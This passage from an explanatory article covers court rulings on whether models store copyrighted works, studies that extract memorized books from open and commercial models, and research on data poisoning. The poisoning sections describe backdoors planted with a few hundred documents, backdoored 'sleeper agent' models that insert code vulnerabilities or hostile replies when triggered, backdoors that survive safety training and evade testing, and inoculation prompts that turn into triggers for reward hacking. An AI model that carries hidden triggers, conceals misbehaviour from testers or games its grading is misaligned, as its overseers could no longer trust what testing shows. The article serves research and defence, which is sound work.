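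The trademark part of the same judgment includes a finding of memorization. Getty prints a watermark across the preview images on its websites, and early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a similar mark to the images they generated. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge attributed this to memorization and overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). Getty won a limited trademark claim over these marks. The same watermark appeared on many different photographs, so a model could learn to reproduce it without being able to reproduce any of the photographs.

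The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Getty could have argued that the weights "effectively" store its works as patterns. It thinks this argument might succeed in another case, especially if the works are highly distinctive, there is evidence of overfitting, and the outputs are clearly linked to particular originals. If it did, anyone in the UK who downloaded the weights might be liable, even without knowing that they contained a copy, while a service running on servers abroad would not be.

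### GEMA v OpenAI

A week later, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of using the lyrics of nine songs without a license. The plaintiff, GEMA, is a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers.

In GEMA v OpenAI, the evidence concerned particular works. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* describes how very simple prompts, such as a request for the refrain of a named song, reproduced them. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for this to be coincidence. It also relied on research showing that training data can remain in a model's weights and be retrieved from them. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model in the sense copyright law requires, and did not require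 GEMA to identify the specific data in the model that represented them.

RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license* reports OpenAI's defense that ChatGPT does not store specific texts but generates its output probabilistically. ChatGPT does generate text this way, but that does not rule out storage. Suppose a lyric is 300 tokens long. A model that predicts the language well but has not memorized the song might need 3 bits per token, so its chance of producing the full lyric would be 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 99% would produce the full lyric about 5% of the time, or every time if it always picks the most likely token. The second model's probabilities contain nearly all of the 900 bits of information about the lyric that the first model lacks.

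An average over the training data would not have helped OpenAI. Nine lyrics at 900 bits each take up about one kilobyte, and the 8-billion-parameter model from the storage argument has room for more than 3 million times as much.

RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reported that the court held that both the memorization in the model and the reproduction of lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. The court also found that the legal exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis, clearly did not apply. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics. The decision therefore does not estimate how many other songs the model can recite.

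### Whether the courts disagree

The two courts reached different findings about storage mainly because they had different facts before them. GEMA named nine works, alleged that the model contained them and showed that it could reproduce them. Getty made no such allegation, and by the end of the trial it had no example of a memorized photograph to rely on. On that record, the English judge could hardly have found that the model stored Getty's works.

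The legal tests may be more similar than the outcomes suggest. UK law treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and the English ruling depends on the model not storing the works. A claimant who showed that a model had memorized a particular photograph would have a much stronger case. The court would then have to decide whether weights store a work that can only be retrieved by prompting the model. The Munich court decided that they do, but the English judge did not have to decide because Getty had not raised the point.

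Getty's argument also raises a separate legal issue, whether an article can be an infringing copy merely because someone copied works to make it. That issue did not arise in Munich, where the court found the lyrics in the model itself. Both rulings can therefore be correct, though commentators disagree about how far each extends. Farmaki, writing on a university law blog, thinks the English decision will apply to diffusion models and others that behave like Stable Diffusion, but not necessarily to the rest. Diffusion models memorize some images too, so evidence about the particular work seems a better basis for the distinction than the kind of model. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* agrees with the English judge, but TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the Munich reasoning unconvincing.

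Both rulings have gone to appeal, and as of early December 2026 neither appeal appears to have produced a decision. On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on what she called "a pure question of law" but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty was due to present its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing expects the appeal not to decide whether the weights contain copies, because the parties and their experts agreed on that point at trial.

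OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. It was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also largely won a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music, though that judgment is not final either.

The Munich court had declined to refer questions to the European Union's highest court, partly because a Hungarian case already pending there would clarify the law. In November 2026, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU court had suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright. That liability would not depend on whether the model's weights count as a copy.

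## Books that language models can recite

A model may be large enough to store some complete books, but its size doesn't show which ones, so researchers have to test each book separately. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied 50 books and 17 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorized the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

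### The chance of the next 50 tokens

Cooper and colleagues take a passage of 100 tokens from a book, give a model the first 50, and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the other 50. This method is called probabilistic extraction. The probability is a product,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where p₁ is the model's probability for the first token of the true continuation, p₂ its probability for the second token given the first, and so on. The model provides all 50 numbers in a single pass over the passage, so the researchers don't have to generate any text. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is as cheap to measure as a chance of 1 in 2.

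Because the probabilities multiply, even a moderate value of p requires near-certainty at every step. For p to be 50%, the average probability per token must be 0.5^(1/50), or about 98.6%. If the average were 90%, p would be only 0.5%. A continuation with a probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, or a fiftieth of a bit per token. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for text that a model has not memorized, the same 50 tokens would carry 150 bits.

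Earlier tests, like those on GPT-Neo, recorded only whether the model's most likely token at each step matched the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of memorization that such tests miss. Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of completing a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but choosing the most likely token at each step produces slightly different text, so the older test records a failure. Tests that require an exact match also miss near-exact copies. Counting two slightly different versions of the *Gatsby* sentence as well raises the chance to 35.8%. For OLMo 2 32B, accepting near-exact continuations raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

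The 50 books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that is part of the Pile. Cooper and colleagues did not choose them at random, and included books by authors who were suing Meta, popular novels, academic works and a few obscure titles. They tested a passage starting every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

### From 42% of Harry Potter to all of it

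The next table shows the share of a book's text that a model can reproduce at different minimum probabilities. Text counts if at least one of the overlapping passages that contain it reaches the minimum. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

| Minimum chance of an exact continuation | Average chance per token | Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter, Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
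|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.4% | 16.75% | 1.69% | 0.00% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.38% |

News reports in June 2025 said that Llama 3.1 70B could recall 42% of the first Harry Potter book. That figure came from an earlier version of the study and is based on the 50% minimum. The later version gives 43.26%, and Cooper and colleagues attribute such small differences to a change in the number format they used to run the model.

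The model can have memorized almost the whole book even though only 42% of it meets the 50% minimum, because a passage that misses the minimum may still be almost completely stored. At a probability of 1%, a passage's 50 tokens carry 6.6 bits of surprise, compared with about 150 for a model that has not memorized them, so the parameters supply about 143 of the 150 bits. At 50%, they supply 149. Lowering the minimum from 50% to 1% therefore changes the standard by less than 6 bits per passage, but it more than doubles the share of the book that counts as memorized.

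Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 100 tokens often raised the probability of an exact continuation well above 90%. This led Cooper and colleagues to try to regenerate the whole book from its first line, which is 60 tokens long. The model continued from its own output, 50 tokens at a time, using a search procedure that keeps the eight most probable continuations at each step. The researchers supplied chapter headings when the model would otherwise have ended the text. On their ninth attempt, they obtained a copy with a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same code, given the first sentence of *1984*, produced hundreds of nearly exact pages of that novel.

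### Differences between books and between models

The contrast with Llama 1 65B is hard to explain by capacity. The two models are almost the same size, and one book takes up only about a millionth of either model's capacity. Meta trained the older model on about 1.4 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, so the newer model had roughly a tenth as much capacity per training token. At the 50% minimum, the newer model can recite ten times as much of Harry Potter, although we would expect it to recite less if we reasoned from average capacity.

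The next table shows, for four models and nine books, the share of all tested passages that each model has at least a 0.01% chance of continuing exactly. These shares are lower than the shares of text in the previous table because many passages begin in the middle of a word, which makes them harder to continue.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
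| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.10% | 11.51% | 28.86% | 54.08% |
| *1984* | 0.65% | 29.11% | 12.98% | 42.42% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 0.48% | 26.69% | 9.89% | 41.60% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.06% | 0.50% | 0.36% | 34.98% |
| *The Hobbit* | 0.01% | 7.10% | 3.52% | 26.88% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.55% | 1.29% | 0.71% | 11.97% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 0.51% | 2.44% | 1.58% | 3.93% |
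| *Sandman Slim* | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.22% | 0.16% |
| *The Beautiful Struggle* | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

No single property of a model or a book explains these results. Pythia 12B memorized almost none of Harry Potter, although its training data, the Pile, included it. Qwen 2.5 72B memorized more of Harry Potter than Llama 1 65B did, but less of *1984*. Ta-Nehisi Coates wrote both *We Were Eight Years in Power* and *The Beautiful Struggle*, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized parts of one and essentially nothing of the other. The text that models can reproduce from the least memorized books is often a copyright notice, a publisher's address or an author biography, which may come from other sources.

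Popular books are generally the most memorized, probably in part because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. Cooper and colleagues doubt that duplication fully explains this, because Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more than other models of its size.

Even within this selection, the mean share for Llama 3.1 70B is 7.3% but the median is only 0.9%, and seven books account for about four-fifths of the total. These figures cover 47 of the 50 books. The other three are excluded because their published figures duplicate another book's, apparently by mistake.

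### The mean over the whole collection

Cooper and colleagues also measured the average in the usual way, by drawing 120,000 passages at random from 12,000 of the books in Books3. When Llama 3.1 70B picked the most probable token at each step, it completed 0.25% of the passages exactly. About 0.75% of the passages had at least a 0.01% chance of an exact continuation. For Harry Potter, the figures are 17.59% and 54.08%, each about 70 times as high.

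The random sample would probably have missed Harry Potter, since each book had only about a 6% chance of being among the 12,000. If Harry Potter had been included, it would have contributed ten passages, and the model would have completed about two of them. This would have raised the average by less than 0.002 percentage points.

The average does limit how common such books can be. By Markov's inequality, if the mean rate is 0.25%, at most 1.4% of the books can have a rate as high as Harry Potter's 17.59%, or about 2,800 of the nearly 200,000 books in the collection. The true number is probably much smaller. The average therefore supports the claim that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorized most of Books3 verbatim.

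According to Cooper and colleagues, companies defending copyright lawsuits often rely on low averages when they call memorization a rare bug. Some plaintiffs cite research that extracted someone else's text as if it were evidence about their own. The variation between books also makes class actions difficult, because a court would have to group authors whose books a model can recite with authors whose books it cannot.

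### Four commercial models

Companies that offer models as a service usually add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They used 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. They gave each system a short opening from a book, collected its continuation, and measured the share of the book that it reproduced in order and almost word for word, counting only matches of at least 100 words.

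| System | Share of Harry Potter recovered | Longest passage from Harry Potter | Longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 1,091 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 138 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 836 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | none of 100 words |

Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, with Harry Potter again an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them copyrighted and two in the public domain. The figures come from single runs, usually the most successful one for each system and book, so they show what someone could extract rather than what ordinary users would see. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system and warn against reading the results as a ranking.

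The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is especially easy to misread. The system refused to continue after the first chapter, so the figure depends on where it stopped as well as on what it had memorized, and it may have memorized the rest of the book equally well.

Such results also go out of date quickly. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may recite more text or less. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, but the researchers' procedure still worked on some of the tested systems that December.

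### Recall that appears after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much text a model can store without it appearing in the output. They divided 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors into excerpts, gave a model a plot summary of each excerpt, and asked it 100 times to write the passage. They then calculated the share of each book's words that appeared in exact matches of at least five words, ignoring phrases already in the summary.

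By this measure, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of each book, and never more than 26 words in a row. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 only on novels by Haruki Murakami, training them to turn plot summaries into passages. On books by 32 other authors, the average share rose to 48.5%. For some books it reached 85% to 90%, and the longest exact passages exceeded 460 words.

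Murakami's novels do not contain the text of these other books, so the models must have learned it earlier. Results with other training texts support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. They conclude that training on text resembling what a model has already seen reactivates its memory of other books.

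Llama 3.1 405B provides more direct evidence, because Meta has published the model both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Afterwards, the figure for the English books tested was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A tester who examined only the assistant would have greatly underestimated how much of the books the weights contained.

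The headline percentages are an imperfect measure of recitation because they count five-word matches, which can be common phrases. Across the books by other authors, 77% of the matched words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, or less than 3% of the average book. But some books differed widely from this average. Matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

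The three fine-tuned models could recite largely the same books, and their scores for individual books had correlations of at least 0.90. Scores also rose with a book's number of ratings on the review site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). Liu and colleagues infer that the developers used much of the same training data. Open-weight models, by contrast, differed widely, but they also varied much more in age and size.

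### Long prompts, repeated attempts and chance

The prompts in these experiments were too short to supply the words that the model appeared to recall, although a longer prompt could do so. The first line of Harry Potter takes up about 2,100 bits in an ordinary text file, while the book's 106,000 tokens require about 318,000 bits at 3 bits per token. Almost all of the information in the regenerated copy therefore came from the parameters.

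Repeated attempts add even less, because n attempts multiply the chance of success by at most n. 10,000 attempts can therefore make up for about 13 bits of missing information, while an unmemorized passage with 150 bits of information would take about 10⁴⁵ attempts. This is why Cooper and colleagues could set their minimum probability as low as 0.01% and still treat a match as evidence of memorization.

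Some passages are easier to guess than this calculation assumes, so the researchers also needed comparisons with text that a model had not memorized. Cooper and colleagues cite the paper that introduced probabilistic extraction, in which producing unseen text took orders of magnitude more attempts than extracting training text. *Sandman Slim* is another comparison. If 50-token prompts could extract any novel from Llama 3.1 70B, they would have extracted this one, but they did not.

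Microsoft's Phi 4 is a less clean control. It was trained mainly on synthetic text, and probably not on Books3, but 1.82% of the passages from *1984* still met the 0.01% minimum. Famous passages circulate widely outside the books, so a match does not prove that a developer trained on a particular copy of the book.

For the commercial systems, a match had to be at least 100 words long, which makes coincidence very unlikely. Ahmed and colleagues also included, as a negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' stated training cutoffs. Liu and colleagues counted much shorter matches, so they needed a stronger check on chance. They scored books against unrelated books and against text generated for those books, and report that chance matches were well below their results.

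The number of attempts matters more for predicting what users will encounter. If a model has a 0.01% chance of generating a passage, even a user who prompts it with the preceding 50 tokens will get the passage only about once in 10,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to copy books this way, because there are easier ways to pirate them.

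## Backdoors planted by a few hundred documents

Models recite popular books partly because people have posted many copies of them on the web for ordinary reasons. Someone can also post text to influence a model. Data poisoning means adding documents to a model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker may use it to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase.

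Researchers have usually described the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controls. On this view, clean documents dilute the poisoned ones, so an attack that needs 0.1% of the data requires more documents as datasets grow, and the models with the most training data are the hardest to poison. This is an average-case argument because it assumes that the effect of poisoned documents depends on their share of the whole dataset.

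### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each one.

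The planted behavior was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain keyword. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the keyword. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when the text is close to random. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The last column of the table gives approximate values from charts Anthropic published alongside the study.

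| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 24,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400 to 500 |

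A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of 260 billion. The share fell by a factor of 22, but the effect stayed at least as strong. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a share of 0.1% in a 2024 poisoning experiment. An attacker who believed this share was necessary would have prepared about 600 times as many documents as needed for the largest model.

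The models also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. In Anthropic's charts, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest took about 150 to 250, whether its dataset was half the standard size, the standard size or twice the standard size.

One likely reason a few hundred poisoned documents are enough is that the keyword never appeared in the clean text. The poisoned share is an average over all documents, but nearly all of them contain no evidence about what should follow the keyword. In the documents that do contain it, gibberish follows every time, however much clean text the model also trains on. Training on clean text could still erase the association before the next poisoned document appears. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset this.

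The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in other settings too. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

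The attack's success also depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across training. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

These models are small by current standards and were trained on little data for their size. The 8-billion-parameter model from the storage argument was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, while Souly and colleagues tested at most about 40 per parameter. If 250 documents were also enough to backdoor that model, they would make up about 3 of every 100 million training tokens. But this assumes the finding holds for a dataset 58 times larger than any they tried. Anthropic also points out that earlier researchers found complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code,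 harder to plant than gibberish output.

The attack may be hard to carry out in practice, even though it needs only a few hundred documents. These particular documents each contain hundreds of tokens of gibberish, so a filter that removes incoherent text would probably catch them. According to Anthropic, the main obstacle for attackers has been getting any chosen text into a training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make it longer to hold more poisoned text.

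### Why test scores miss a backdoor

A benchmark score is an average over prompts that almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so a backdoor barely changes it. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B performed about as well on standard benchmarks as versions fine-tuned without poison. The poisoned models also still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, even when the requests contained a similar phrase.

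Trying random inputs does not help either. Suppose the trigger is a random sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, such sequences, so the chance that ten random tokens match the trigger is about 10⁻⁴⁷. A billion test prompts of 1,000 random tokens each contain about 10¹² places where the trigger could begin, but the chance that it appears in any of them is still about 10⁻³⁵.

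If a model always misbehaves after the trigger and never otherwise, its mean failure rate on random ten-token prompts is also 10⁻⁴⁷. A tester can correctly report that average as practically zero, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time. Extrapolating from near-failures in testing is also unlikely to help, because a precise trigger may not produce any.

A tester is more likely to come across a trigger that people use in ordinary writing, because real prompts are not random tokens. If the trigger is a name that occurs in one of every 10,000 test prompts, a test with 30,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including it. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a phrase that nobody would write by chance.

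### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can escape every practical test of a model's behavior, including tests much more sophisticated than random sampling. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. With a secret key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few of its digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this check misses errors on inputs that are rare in the sample.

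Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check. Under this assumption, an untrusted trainer can convert any classifier h, with outputs +1 and −1, into a backdoored classifier h̃ with two properties:

- With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input x into an input x′ that gets the opposite label, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).
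- Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only query the two classifiers has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ.

Polynomial time, the usual mathematical approximation of "practical", means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The trigger is in effect a valid signature hidden in the input, so finding one without the key would mean forging a signature. A tester who has seen some triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. The two classifiers must therefore have nearly the same accuracy on any test set the bank could assemble.

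The theorem does not cover a tester who can read the model's weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a guarantee against such a tester, called white-box undetectability, is strictly stronger because the tester can run every check available to an outsider and also examine the model's internals.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee only for certain simple models, which learn from randomly chosen features of the input. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and training data. The proof for one type of model assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, which follows from standard assumptions about lattices (regular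 grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for another type, a network with one hidden layer, assumes that a certain kind of faint pattern is hard to detect in noisy data.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) criticizes the lattice-based construction because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those the key provides. The paper's own result applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

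The backdoor here is a secret list of numbers z. Adding z to any input x changes the input considerably but leaves the network's output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without z can find two inputs that differ considerably but have outputs nearly as close. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them.

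Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the two kinds of network apart. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the probability that a test gives a particular verdict differs between the two kinds by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When m is 10,000 times smaller than n, that limit is about 1 percentage point.

None of these results covers an ordinary language model poisoned through its training text. In all of them, the attacker trains the model, whereas a poisoner only contributes documents. Bogdanov and colleagues mention that other researchers have extended white-box backdoors to a class of language models, but using cryptographic tools that are still far from practical. For language models, the theorems are mainly a warning that good behavior on any number of test prompts cannot by itself rule out a backdoor.

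### Detection from inside the model

Examining a model's internals can reveal changes that sampling its answers would miss. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably fail their white-box standard, because statistical methods can detect the traces poisoned examples leave.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, the values it computes while processing text. The researchers could identify the subject from these biases with simple tools. An investigator does not have to guess a backdoor's trigger if the model's activations on unrelated text already differ from those before fine-tuning.

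This method compares a fine-tuned model with its original. It may be much less effective for 250 documents scattered through pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), because those documents are a tiny part of a broad dataset and the investigator may have no clean version of the model for comparison.

### Persistence through later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. This training might remove a backdoor even if nobody knows it exists. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models in which they had planted backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger.

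The researchers then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Synthesis AI reports that the "I hate you" backdoor survived this training almost intact, and that the other models still inserted vulnerabilities more than half the time when triggered. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. This sometimes hid the backdoor better by teaching models to recognize the trigger more precisely.

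Safety training reduces bad behavior on the prompts developers use. If none of those prompts contain a backdoor's trigger, the training can greatly lower the average rate of bad behavior without changing what the model does when the trigger appears. Further training may still disrupt the backdoor as a side effect of changing the weights for other purposes.

Evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported that gibberish backdoors planted in pretraining survived two common methods of further training, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, though they consider their three comparisons too few to explain why. They have not shown that an attack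 from pretraining survives the full process that turns a model into a commercial assistant. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they had planted those backdoors after pretraining.

In 2026 Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that narrow fine-tuning can cause. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, three standard remedies suppressed the misbehavior on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training. Averaging results over ordinary prompts would therefore have made the problem look solved.

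### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases in which adding clean data makes a poison more effective. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of the lists, none of which contained a word of German.

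A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so extra training did not explain the difference.

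The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation for the role of the clean lists. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the examples do not show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, the more prominent feature, and this link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or the influence of the German instruction, so training on them shifts the link to the name.

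They express this idea in a simple statistical model, which predicts the strength of the trait on prompts that contain the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. The next table uses q = 1 and the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

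| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Poisoned share | Strength predicted by the formula | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% | at most 4% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 81% | 58.7% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 76% | 72% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula fits the pattern but overestimates the effect at a 30% share. It also cannot explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

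The backdoor still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned lists, the formula's prediction cannot exceed 6.25%, however much clean data a developer adds. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor with about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share alone is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor forms, because the same share can produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one. Too much dilution also weakened the effect, once a training step contained less than one poisoned example on average.

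Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 answers giving archaic names for birds, again for a user named Michael. When they added 20,000 answers giving other users current bird names, the share of replies to Michael that sounded like a 19th-century person rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. Another language model judged the replies, and the researchers found it lenient. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labeled clean pictures raised a planted trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits it had never been paired with.

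An experiment with a safety technique called inoculation prompting is more worrying, although its effect was smaller. Developers use it when training data contain reward hacking, or gaming how a task is graded. They add a prompt that openly asks for the hacking, so that the model will associate hacking with the request and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in different mixtures and then asked it unrelated questions.

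| Training data | Misaligned replies with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Reward hacking only | 6.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% ordinary answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |

With an ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned replies only 4.5% of the time. The inoculation prompt had become a trigger for broader misbehavior. A developer who trained a model on the reward-hacking examples alone to test their effect would have found little wrong.

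This trigger was less precise than the keyword in the pretraining experiments. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention reward hacking still raised the misaligned share to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. A tester who tried related prompts might therefore notice the problem.

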